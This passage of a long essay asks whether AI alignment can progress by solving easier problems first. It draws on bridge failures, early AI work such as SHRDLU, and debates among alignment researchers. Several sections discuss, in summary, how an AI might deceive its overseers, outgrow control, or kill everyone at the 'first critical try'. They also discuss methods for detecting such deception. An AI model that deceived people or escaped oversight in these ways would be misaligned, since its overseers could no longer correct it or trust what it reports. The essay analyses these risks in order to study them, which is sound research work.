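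Here θ is the angle of twist, J is the deck's inertia, k is its stiffness, c is the structure's damping, U is the wind speed, and a depends on the deck's shape. The wind reduces the damping, so twists die away while U is below c/a and grow above that speed.

Structural damping is roughly proportional to √(J·k), where J is the deck's rotational inertia and k is its torsional stiffness, so lighter and more flexible decks become unstable at lower wind speeds. Suppose a heavy deck would become unstable at 120 miles per hour, a wind speed it will probably never experience. A deck of the same shape with a quarter of the inertia and a quarter of the stiffness would become unstable at 30 miles per hour, a speed many storms reach. If each twist is then 3% larger than the last, a twist of half a degree grows to more than nine degrees after a hundred twists.

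The older bridges could not have revealed this problem, however many of them stood, because a heavy deck stays still in ordinary winds whether or not a light one would twist. Better warnings came by the end of the 1930s, when the roadways of several slender bridges began to move unexpectedly. Engineers added cables but did not understand the motion well enough to agree on where to put them.

Bridge engineering recovered from the collapse, which killed no people. Engineers tested scale models in wind tunnels, and in 1950 Washington State opened a replacement with a wider deck and deep, open trusses that let the air through. In 2022 Turkey opened a suspension bridge with a main span of 2,023 metres, more than twice as long as Tacoma's. The recovery fits Kwa's account, because a model in a wind tunnel is an easier version of the problem. But engineers adopted the right easier version only after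 a full-size bridge designed using the wrong one had collapsed.

### The bridge-failure studies

Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, thought the Tacoma Narrows collapse was one of a series. In 1977 he and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, examined four large metal bridges that had collapsed after engineers extended an existing design to a new situation. Sibly's thesis also briefly discussed a bridge that failed in 1970, the same year another bridge of its type fell.

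| Year | Bridge | Type | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron beams | Fell just after workers added gravel to the roadbed |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | Fell in a gale with a train on it |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Fell during construction, killing 75 of 86 workers |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Twisted apart in the wind |
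| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Both fell during construction |

Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" rather than designers ignoring the accepted rules. The engineers who develop a design method know why it works and where it stops working. After years of success, their successors forget its limits, and eventually someone uses the method outside those limits. People can also treat past success as a substitute for understanding. The government inspector who passed the Dee bridge in 1846 disliked the design, and he virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be holding up.

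The gaps between the failures are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker conceded that this might be coincidence, but also suggested that each generation of engineers might be failing to pass on its knowledge to the next. In 1993, Petroski used this idea to forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to a tower, would fail catastrophically around 2000. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported his forecast.

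No bridge of the kind forecast to fail around 2000 did so. Petroski pointed instead to two footbridges that had closed after swaying alarmingly, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. An article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) also counted the London closure as a possible major failure and predicted the next one for around 2030. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover magazine that the 2007 date "might still be in the range". A range of seven years either side of 2000 covers about half of a 30-year cycle, so a failure at a random date would have a roughly even chance of confirming the forecast.

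The list of past failures is flexible too. It leaves out the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which collapsed in December 1967 and killed 46 people. One could exclude it because a crack had grown over its 40-year life, whereas the others failed young. But US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* quotes investigators who found that nobody in 1927, when the bridge was designed, knew its material was open to that kind of cracking, which sounds a lot like a new type of behaviour. The Tay bridge is on the list but fits less well than it should, since none of its spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to.

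Four intervals chosen in this way are very weak evidence for a cycle. The failures are better evidence for Sibly and Walker's explanation, which does not require them to occur at regular intervals. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, valued the collapses for what they reveal about how engineers design. The footbridges also support the explanation. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers had ignored this because it had never mattered. The two new bridges naturally swung at close to that rate. Once they began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the bridges swing further. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to expose any such weakness, yet it still swayed on its first day. Large road bridges had swayed under crowds in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge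 designers treated those cases as oddities.

Neither Sibly nor Petroski counted the times when engineers extended a design and it worked. The Forth Bridge in Scotland was one such success, and it encouraged the builders at Quebec. The studies show how a run of successes can mislead people, but not how often it does. Petroski (1995) wrote in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that engineers paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress. If he was right, AI developers are in a bad position to notice the limits of their methods, because their field is moving much faster than bridge building ever did.

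### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Bridge engineers were already building bridges and had to correct one mistake, whereas critics of early AI researchers said that more work of the same kind would never achieve the researchers' goal.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a program he wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice. Machine translation also fell short of expectations. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, and five American government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years trying to turn them into translators. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the problem, concluded that the many problems researchers had solved were simply the easiest ones.

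The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected these cases in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He objected to two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". On that definition, he wrote, a man who climbed a tree could claim to be on his way to the Moon. Climbing a 30-metre tree does shorten the distance by about one part in 13 million, but nothing the man learns about branches helps with the rest of the journey. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. People who commit it assume that an early success is the first in a series of steps that ends at the goal.

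A forum post called *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* makes the same point with Mount Everest in place of the tree. One reply named the opposite mistake the "Mountaineer's Fallacy Fallacy", in which someone works fruitlessly on the main problem when they should work on adjacent ones until its important parts become clear. Nobody could have designed a Moon rocket in 1700, for instance, and a person who wanted one would have done better to study falling bodies. Both mistakes are possible, so the tree comparison can't settle whether a given piece of research will help with the later problem. To judge that, someone has to identify what the research contributes to the later problem, or what it relies on that the later problem lacks.

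Dreyfus himself asked whether AI researchers were moving along a continuum on which progress gets steadily harder, or faced a break that their methods could not cross. He thought they faced a break in chess, because human players first notice which part of the board matters and only then work through possible moves, while a program has to search through everything, and the number of positions grows exponentially. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching around 200 million positions a second. Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, once computers were fast enough for the approach Dreyfus had dismissed.

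### SHRDLU and the blocks world

Dreyfus's criticism of SHRDLU was better founded. SHRDLU was a program Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. It controlled a simulated hand that moved coloured blocks on a table, and a person could give it orders and ask it questions in ordinary English. The program could work out what the word "it" referred to. If someone said they owned nothing that supported a pyramid and then asked whether they owned the box, SHRDLU would answer no, because a pyramid was resting in the box.

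Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at the institute, called such a setting a micro-world. They admitted that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false if applied to the real world, but they planned to build many of them and learn from them. They expected even a subject like bargaining to rest on a small set of facts. Their reasoning was very similar to Kwa's stepping-stone argument.

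In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus explained why he thought the approach had failed. Physicists can study a simple system in isolation and then build up to complicated ones because the same laws govern both. He argued that everyday understanding has no such separate parts. Minsky and Papert had used the example of a girl, Janet, who tells a friend that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. To follow this, one has to know about owning and wanting things, and about persuading and sometimes misleading people, and understanding each of these requires understanding others. SHRDLU handled ownership by attaching a label to a block. Simon pointed out that it had no information about how anyone comes to own something, or why it might matter when someone else wants to move it.

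Another program from the same period shows the problem more plainly. In 1968 Adolfo Guzman wrote software that could pick out the separate blocks in a line drawing of a pile by looking at the shapes of the corners where lines met. David Waltz built on it with a program that could also tell shadows and cracks from edges. This was real progress within the blocks world, but the method relied on straight edges, so it was useless on drawings of curved objects. Researchers could have made it perfect for blocks without coming any closer to a program that recognised a face.

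By 1973 several people had tried to extend SHRDLU, and the institute acknowledged in a funding proposal that they had made little progress. Winograd himself later called the programs of that time "brittle".

### What language models show about Dreyfus

Dreyfus's 1965 paper claimed that significant progress on problems like explaining Janet's offer would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, of which the human brain was the only known example. Taken literally, that was wrong, because modern language models running on digital computers can explain the offer. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, criticized the paper and made fun of Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

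By 1992, however, Dreyfus was making a narrower claim. He wrote that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, but that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had reached a dead end. He also welcomed the rival school, neural networks, which an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) described as relying on statistics rather than logic. Language models belong to this rival school. They learn from examples, and nobody built them by enlarging SHRDLU, so they do not vindicate the research he criticised. His narrower claim has held up well. *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a series that assesses old forecasts about AI, quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's view that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive.

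But in 2012 Dreyfus was still writing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was possible at all. That claim is hard to defend now, although one can still dispute whether language models understand what they write in the sense he cared about. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* reports that people are citing his 1965 paper as a vindicated warning about today's systems. They are relying on his judgement about rule-based programs to criticise the alternative to those programs.

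The history of neural networks also complicates the lesson for safety research. Frank Rosenblatt began building simple ones in the late 1950s. After a long dormant period, others revived the approach in the 1980s, and language models descend from that work. AI therefore did advance through easier problems, as Kwa would expect, but anyone choosing between neural networks and SHRDLU in 1970 based on their demonstrations would surely have chosen SHRDLU. Good results in an easy setting did not show which research would lead further. The work on blocks was not entirely wasted, because researchers now use block-stacking puzzles to test how well language models plan.

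### Does control have a ceiling?

In the 2024 exchange, the commenter who questioned Kwa's reference class made a stronger claim than Dreyfus's verdict that one approach had reached its limit. The commenter held that there are fundamental limits to how far anyone can control a fully autonomous, self-learning system, whatever approach they use. The commenter accepted that developers could make limited progress on alignment by getting such a system to start off doing more of what people want.

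A cap does not by itself make a technology unsafe or useless. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no heat engine, however well made, can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

For a steam engine working between 180°C and 40°C, or 453 and 313 kelvin, the maximum possible efficiency is 31%. Engines of Carnot's day managed only a few per cent, which was enough to drive mills and ships, so the limit was well above what people needed.

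The commenter saw this and asked whether the possible degree of control exceeds the degree needed to prevent eventual human extinction. The objection succeeds only if safety requires more control than any design allows. To show that, its defenders would need a way of measuring control that applies to both quantities. They would then have to prove an upper limit on the control possible with every design developers might use, including designs nobody has thought of, and prove that safety requires more than that limit.

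Some results in computer science do apply to all possible designs. Under Rice's theorem, for example, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in some specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe. Engineers already prove things about particular programs, which they write so that such proofs are feasible, and a developer needs only one system that is both useful and checkable. It would matter more if someone showed that no system with superhuman abilities could be written in a checkable way, and that no weaker assurance would be enough.

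The claim that control will eventually be lost also needs an argument. If a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it is 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. Over a long enough time, catastrophe becomes practically certain. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe never drops below about 90%. The claim that loss of control is inevitable therefore depends on showing that people, or the systems themselves, could not keep lowering the risk. In the exchange, the commenter states these limits without deriving them, so the ceiling remains a hypothesis. It would defeat Kwa's argument completely if somebody proved it.

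### Who chooses the cases

Kwa chose a rocket that lands as his example, and his critics can choose the Tacoma Narrows Bridge or SHRDLU, but neither side picks its examples at random. Histories of technology tend to cover problems that were solved, which favours Kwa, while the literature on structural failures favours his critics. A well-read person on either side could keep producing examples indefinitely.

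Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, thinks that people should stop comparing AI with rockets altogether. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, was answering one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who often uses rocketry and computer security as analogies. Pope listed things that researchers can do to neural networks and that would ruin a rocket:

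- They can swap neighbouring layers of a network, and it loses little performance.
- They can record how a network's numbers change when it learns a task, then add that change to another copy to give it the same skill, or subtract it to remove the skill.
- They can join parts of two different networks without retraining them.
- They can double a network's size or its training data and change nothing else, and it usually works better.

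Pope suggested that machine learning is unusually forgiving compared with rocketry, where doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks without changing anything else would probably make it explode. Computer security is hard, he argued, because attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. He saw nobody searching for gaps in a training method like this, and considered a method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution. He accepted that a badly misaligned AI would become an adversary, but denied that this makes today's research on training adversarial.

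One reader replied that the rocket analogy was about alignment, whereas Pope's examples were about capabilities. A rocket will miss the Moon if someone doubles its thrust during a manoeuvre, even if nothing explodes. The reply has some force, because a larger network's better performance on its tasks does not show that it pursues what its developers intend. Pope's best example for optimists is probably classical statistical theory's incorrect prediction that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which shows that experts can also be too pessimistic when they extrapolate.

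Pope's argument also creates a problem for defenders of current research. If machine learning is too strange for intuitions from rocketry to apply, then Kwa's rocket example does not apply either. Pope bases his optimism on direct evidence about neural networks, and someone who agrees with him about analogies has to argue from that evidence.

A fair test of Kwa's general claim has to include failures, so it would start with problems written down before anyone knew how they would turn out. Judges who did not know the outcomes would then decide which attempts had started with an easier, related problem. The test would also need enough cases in which the technology became far more powerful, because Kwa's claim covers those cases and they are the ones that resemble superintelligence. Even if starting with an easier problem raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, a study with the usual statistical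 standards would need nearly 100 problems approached that way, and as many that were not, to detect the difference.

No published study seems to come close to this. Walker later analysed 120 structural failures, a much larger set than the famous bridges, and *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures* (1985) cites his work. But Walker's set includes no successes for comparison. Simon's 1957 forecasts have the right form because he published them with a deadline, but there were only four, all from one optimistic forecaster.

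### Olah's scale of difficulty

Some researchers use past projects only to say how hard they expect alignment to be. In 2023 Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, posted a diagram of possible difficulties with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. Making steam engines safe took a lot of patient work. The Apollo programme took an enormous amount of money and the labour of about 400,000 people. P vs NP, which Stephen Cook framed in 1971, is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A government could not get an answer by hiring that many people, because few are able to work on it and nobody knows which new idea it needs.

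In 2026 a writer on alignment tried to find out where the field stands on this scale by estimating how much work each project took. These are the results in person-years, meaning one person working full-time for a year:

| Project | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of steam engines | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
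| P vs NP, so far | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The writer then asked how far the older projects had come after the same amount of work. By about 1870, after roughly 3,600 person-years, engineers knew in outline how to make steam engines safe, and after 27,000 they had mostly finished. Rocketry reached the same totals between 1945 and 1954, when rockets could fly about 200 miles and most informed people thought a Moon landing was generations away. AI safety looked less advanced than steam safety had been at that stage, but more advanced than rocketry. The writer concluded that alignment is probably harder than steam safety and easier than Apollo, and guessed that the work is 10% to 20% done.

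Language models produced these figures, and the writer presented them as rough. For AI safety, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave noticeably different answers to similar requests. One of ChatGPT's estimates was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. The writer could find no clear reason for the difference and used the lowest and highest figures overall. The steam estimate appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. It allows 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors but describes them as 500 to 1,500 people over 45 years, which comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The steam and Apollo figures are also not quite comparable, because the first covers only safety and the second covers all of rocketry.

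Even with better figures, the main difficulty is that effort does not measure progress. Mathematicians may have put nearly as much work into P vs NP as engineers had put into steam safety by 1870, and they have mostly learned which approaches fail. The agencies that funded machine translation in the 1950s could have reported their spending accurately and still had no idea how much work remained. Anyone who compares AI safety with steam safety in 1870 has to judge separately how much of the work so far will eventually be useful. The 10% to 20% figure depends mostly on that judgement, and counting person-years does not help to make it.

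The writer acknowledged that placing alignment near P vs NP requires believing that much of today's safety research will contribute nothing to controlling a superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance that very few people are working on or that nobody has thought of yet. The writer doubted both. In most fields, people make things safe by adding precautions one at a time and fixing the gaps, and alignment seemed more likely to resemble air safety than cryptography. But air safety also depended on a science of how air flows, and the writer allowed that alignment might need a comparable science that does not exist yet. If alignment does need one, adding researchers to the present lines of work would bring the field closer to its goal only if some of them were helping to develop that science.

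## The objection that the wrong easier problems are being solved

Researchers can solve an easier problem related to a hard one without helping to solve the hard one. In February 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth explained how this happens with a parable about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

### The drive to Los Angeles

The friends have no online maps. One works on the main question, which highway to take for most of the way, and eventually settles on Interstate 5. Meanwhile, another finds a good route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo. The route looks helpful because both towns lie between the two cities and San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. But the towns are near the coast and Interstate 5 runs far inland, so the friends never use it.

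The choice of highway is the bottleneck, the part of the problem whose solution determines what the other parts look like. Whoever works on it only has to find one suitable highway, while anyone who works on another part before the friends have chosen needs a result that fits whichever highway they choose. Wentworth concluded that work on side problems has to generalise more than work on the bottleneck. Many people would expect the opposite, since a side problem seems modest and safe.

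That leaves two safe ways to contribute. A friend can work on the bottleneck, or do something that would help on almost any route, such as checking the tyres or learning the streets around the hotel.

The parable is difficult for Kwa because the stretch from Monterey is, by any ordinary test, an easier, related problem. It is shorter than the whole drive, needs the same skills and leads in the right direction. Today's safety problems could be related to the superintelligence problem in the same way, and their solutions could still be useless for it. For example, researchers can check some AI agents by reading the text the agents write while they reason. Wentworth found it hard to believe that a far superhuman system would use human language internally. If he is right, better ways of reading that text will not help with such a system.

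### Fields that advance in small parts

Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued against catubc's proposal in 2024, replied that many fields have no big central problem that one technique could solve. He wrote that most of the work in medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess consists of improving small components that combine easily. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, is another example. One team can look for better training data while others improve the network's design or build faster chips, and none needs to know what the others will find.

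The gains also tend to multiply. If four teams each make training 10% more effective, the total improvement is 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46%. If a new network design then cancels one team's gain, the other three still give a 33% improvement. Greenblatt noted that even large design changes often keep many components of earlier designs.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* applies similar reasoning to spaceflight. It responds to a story that compares alignment research to trying to reach the Moon without understanding the theory of how things move in space. Newtonian mechanics was useful for getting there, but engineers also had to solve a host of other problems, many at least as difficult.

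Wentworth answered that fields like deep learning advance piece by piece because they have already solved their central problem. He may be partly right, but his claim is hard to test, since one can say that any field advancing this way must already have solved its central problem. Researchers need to know at the time whether that problem is still unsolved, and Greenblatt thought that people often can't tell. He wrote that many people in deep learning failed to notice when the field had solved its central problem, and that some may still not have noticed. In that case, it can be reasonable to bet on an existing approach even if nobody can show that it will be enough.

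A mechanical engineer in the same discussion thought the answer depended on how closely one looks. When engineers develop a new surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually finding out what the robot has to do, such as which instruments it must hold and how far it must move. If they get that wrong, even the best design will be wrong. Progress in robotics as a whole looks more like many small advances, including PID control. Yet over any five-year period, one or two problems tend to hold the field back. The engineer's examples were gearboxes, then motor power or slow processors, and now batteries and machine vision.

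Better gearboxes remained useful after gearboxes stopped being the bottleneck, because later robots still needed them. Alignment researchers are in a harder position because they don't know which of their components a superintelligence would still need.

### Will the paradigm change first?

AI's current paradigm, or basic approach, is to train large neural networks on data. Greenblatt and Wentworth agreed that a change of paradigm can make a lot of earlier work useless, but disagreed about whether one will come before AI systems replace human researchers.

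Greenblatt thought today's safety research might only have to make it safe to hand over all technical work to AI systems built with current methods. Those systems would then deal with any later paradigm. Even for wildly superhuman AI, he thought that using current methods carefully, with plenty of experiments, might reduce the risk of handing over to perhaps 25%, and possibly much lower. A 25% risk would be unacceptable in most engineering, so this is a defence of the research, not a claim that its methods are good enough.

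Wentworth considered it extremely obvious that the paradigm would change before superintelligence. He also rejected the plan of handing the whole problem to AI, because people would first need to understand a good deal about what generalises to a new paradigm to judge the AI's research. He couldn't think of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on a far superhuman system.

Greenblatt replied that developers might reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up deep learning. He added that they could also choose to stay with deep learning so that their safety tools still applied, even if another approach was more competitive. Wentworth granted that someone could try this, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone would, and he wasn't sure it would work even in principle.

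AI systems have become much more capable since that exchange and are still built on neural networks. This supports Greenblatt's position only weakly, because AI systems that do large amounts of research could find a new paradigm quickly, and Greenblatt expected them to find one eventually. His proposal for keeping the current paradigm also depends on developers giving up a competitive advantage.

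### Betting on a likely route

The friend who planned the coastal stretch might have had a good reason. If the group was probably going to take the coast road, it made sense to start planning that part before anyone had decided.

Suppose one research result would be worth 10 if a particular route to safe superintelligence is the right one, and nothing otherwise, while a more general result would be worth 4 on every route. If the particular route has a 65% chance of being right, the specific result is worth 6.5 in expectation, which makes it the better choice. At 5%, it is worth only 0.5. The two results are equal at 40%. Greenblatt and Wentworth could both accept this calculation and still recommend different research, because they would assign the route different probabilities.

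The value of 10 also has to measure only the improvement over what would have happened without the research. If companies on the likely route would fix a problem anyway because their customers complain about it, a safety researcher who fixes it six months earlier has added much less than 10. The hundredth researcher on a popular route also probably adds less than the first.

The friends could instead wait to plan the details until they have chosen a highway, which wastes no effort. But this only works if they still have enough time before they leave. Researchers who expect superintelligence soon therefore have a stronger reason to bet on a route early.

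### Soares's review of research plans

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a similar criticism in July 2022 by going through the field plan by plan. He believed that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment failed to follow. He called this the "sharp left turn" and considered it the central difficulty that most researchers were missing. His tally looked like this:

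| Number of approaches | Soares's judgement |
|---|---|
| About 3, all supported by MIRI | Attack part of the central difficulty |
| 1 or 2 | Might address it if they succeed far beyond his expectations |
| About 2 | Might make AI slightly safer if other research solves it |
| At least 9 | Assume it away or hope to avoid it |

Soares acknowledged that MIRI had funded or offered to fund most of the people whose work he thought would help, and that this was no coincidence. The tally therefore mainly shows how the field looks to someone who shares MIRI's view of the problem. He also wrote most of the researchers' side of the discussion, in imaginary dialogues, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans.

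One of these plans was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but he wrote that nobody has any idea how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing it. Truthfulness is harder to define because it depends on what people understand from the AI's answers. He concluded that the plan assumes a solution to the hard problem instead of contributing one.

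A co-author of the paper on truthful AI, who had written most of its appendix on alignment, replied in the comments that truthfulness training was never meant as a plan for solving the central problems. The appendix had said that researchers would run into many of the same difficulties. The paper was partly about governing AI and partly meant to encourage work, such as interpretability, that could help with both truthfulness and alignment. If so, Soares was right that the research left the central problems unsolved, but solving them was not its aim.

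The other plan, eliciting latent knowledge, came from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its researchers want to train a second system, called a reporter, to reveal what an AI system knows. In Soares's version of the plan, a third system would use this information to expose bad behaviour so that further training could remove it. He raised several objections:

- The AI might gain new abilities in ways that its training does not control. Humans, for example, built up most of their technical knowledge through culture, while their genes changed little.
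- The AI's concepts might suddenly become too strange for the reporter. A scientist who had learned to read what animals see from their brain activity would not be able to follow a human thinking about abstract mathematics.
- A reporter capable enough to keep up would itself have to stay honest as it became more powerful, which is the same problem that the truthfulness plan has.

Christiano replied that these objections were too vague to guide research. His team wrote down specific ways an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations, for example through longer chains of deduction or trial and error after release. They checked whether a proposed alignment method would carry over too, and added any gap they found to a list of problems to solve. He went through four ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, including by working out how to think better. He thought some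 of them posed real problems, but none looked fatal to the approach. He asked what kind of thinking Soares believed would defeat it.

Wentworth objected that a researcher who works only on difficulties that are already concrete will fail whenever the hard part is making the difficulty concrete. Christiano answered with an example from cryptography, which he admitted was unfair to his critics. In it, a cryptographer finds that an attacker can secretly intercept and read two people's messages, and starts working on a defence. A sceptic calls this a distraction, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano thought working on known attacks was the right way to make progress, and that a researcher who suspects a deeper problem should be able to point to examples of it. Wentworth seems to have largely accepted this answer.

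Another defender of the project thought Soares was focused on the wrong problem. Even if an AI's abilities grew smoothly, this commenter wrote, developers who trained powerful systems with current methods would still cause a catastrophe, and the project was meant to help with that. The advice to work on the bottleneck helps only people who have identified it correctly, and experienced alignment researchers disagree about what it is.

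Soares called the problem "normally hard" and thought that very little effort was going into it. He praised Wentworth's research programme, which looks for concepts that any intelligent system would find useful, because it would solve a large part of the problem if it worked. He didn't expect it to work, but wrote that he would be much more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent programmes of this kind. If each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 6% with three programmes and 87% with a hundred. This calculation only holds if the programmes would fail for different reasons, since a hundred that relied on the same false assumption would do no better than one.

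*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* echoes his alarm that the field is not on track, but recommends different work. It treats the alignment of superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. On that view, the field mostly needs much more work on questions researchers can already test.

### Do researchers choose what is easy to study?

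Critics accuse alignment researchers of choosing problems that are easy to study over those that matter for safe superintelligence, like the man in an old joke who searches for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Some critics suspect a commercial reason for this choice.

The LessWrong user plex made this argument in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* by comparing interpretability research to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The figure surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex suspected that interpretability was coming to dominate alignment research for a similar reason. A company that can see inside its models can find where they work inefficiently and build better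 ones. As evidence, plex noted that the designers of a faster alternative to a standard component of language models had used interpretability tests to evaluate designs.

Commenters doubted the history. One wrote that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which would have been little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to start from existing military rockets, so the military had already paid for much of the technology the two programmes shared.

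Commenters also offered other explanations for the popularity of interpretability. One knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that had depended on it. This commenter wrote that researchers like the field because they can define a project clearly, make progress and quickly learn whether an idea works, while most research that could help with superintelligence offers none of this and is miserable to do. The same commenter often argues that more people should do that research anyway, and agreed that one could reasonably accuse the field of working where progress is easiest rather than where it is most needed. But that could be true without a hidden commercial motive. Someone else suggested that interpretability attracts young researchers partly because it prepares them for well-paid engineering jobs. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by its main claim and noted that the commenters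 had raised other reasons.

Some interpretability researchers now want to use their tools to build models. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again. *Intentional design*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to an open-loop controller, which acts without measuring the result as it goes. It proposes closing the loop so that developers can steer the model as it learns. This could help them prevent unwanted goals, but it could also help them make models more capable. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts that capability gains would come first, because it is easier to see where a network is inefficient than to understand it well enough to align it.

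Research done for commercial or military reasons can still be useful for other purposes, as the naval work on automatic steering showed. Researchers also have good reason to work where they can see what is happening, which is why the Franklin Institute made one of its boilers out of glass.

Choosing a project only by its chance of success would be a mistake, because it ignores what the result would be worth. A project with an 80% chance of producing something worth 1 has an expected value of 0.8, while one with a 2% chance of producing something worth 100 has an expected value of 2. If employers reward finished papers, most researchers will choose the first project. But researchers can check the 80% against the record of similar projects, whereas the 2% and the 100 are guesses that a researcher could hold for a whole career without finding out they were wrong. This is a good reason for some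 caution about the harder projects.

### A test for research projects

To judge whether a project is likely to help with superintelligence, one can ask the researchers which later problem the result would help solve and what assumption must hold for it to be useful there. The friend planning the coastal stretch could easily have answered that the later problem was the full route to Los Angeles and the assumption was that the group would take the coast road. The friends could then have discussed how likely that assumption was before anyone spent an afternoon on the plan.

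Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose work Soares also discussed, provide a real example in their published test for image classifiers, which uses pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so a classifier could learn either one. The unlabelled pictures include mismatches, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". A classifier does well if it identifies both features that could explain the labels and keeps both possibilities open.

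Armstrong described the later problem as updating an AI system's goal, as its picture of the world becomes more detailed, so that the goal still matches what people want. For the test to help with that, methods that work on image classifiers have to carry over to far more capable systems. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, doubted that they would and compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Gorman argued that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study today, and that some of the methods may generalise, which she described as a hopeful statement. The project depends on the methods carrying over, and in 2022 its researchers hoped they would but had little evidence.

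An answer like "this will help us understand AI better" is too vague, because no experiment could disprove the assumption behind it. A stronger answer would be that a method for detecting deception in one model should also work on a model ten times larger, because both represent deception in a similar way. If the method fails on the larger model, the result helps researchers decide whether to continue.

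Some valuable research would fail this test. The study of falling bodies would have failed it in 1700, but it was worth doing for other reasons, and so is much safety research. If researchers can't say how their work would help with superintelligence, funders can still support it to make current systems safer, and they should then check whether it does.

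## The objection that superintelligence allows no trial and error

Even researchers who work on the right problem have to test their solution. Engineers have usually done this by building something, watching it fail and trying again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence, because a serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

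### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that most of the danger comes from the first critical try, the first use of a system so powerful that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. He accepted that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that they can't align a lethal system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. In his view, the alignment they achieve by training it in safe conditions has to carry over to conditions where mistakes are fatal.

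Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that with unlimited retries they would eventually work out its contents themselves. He thought developers could not avoid the problem by stopping at weak systems, because he expected several other groups to be able to build a dangerous system within about two years of the first group that could.

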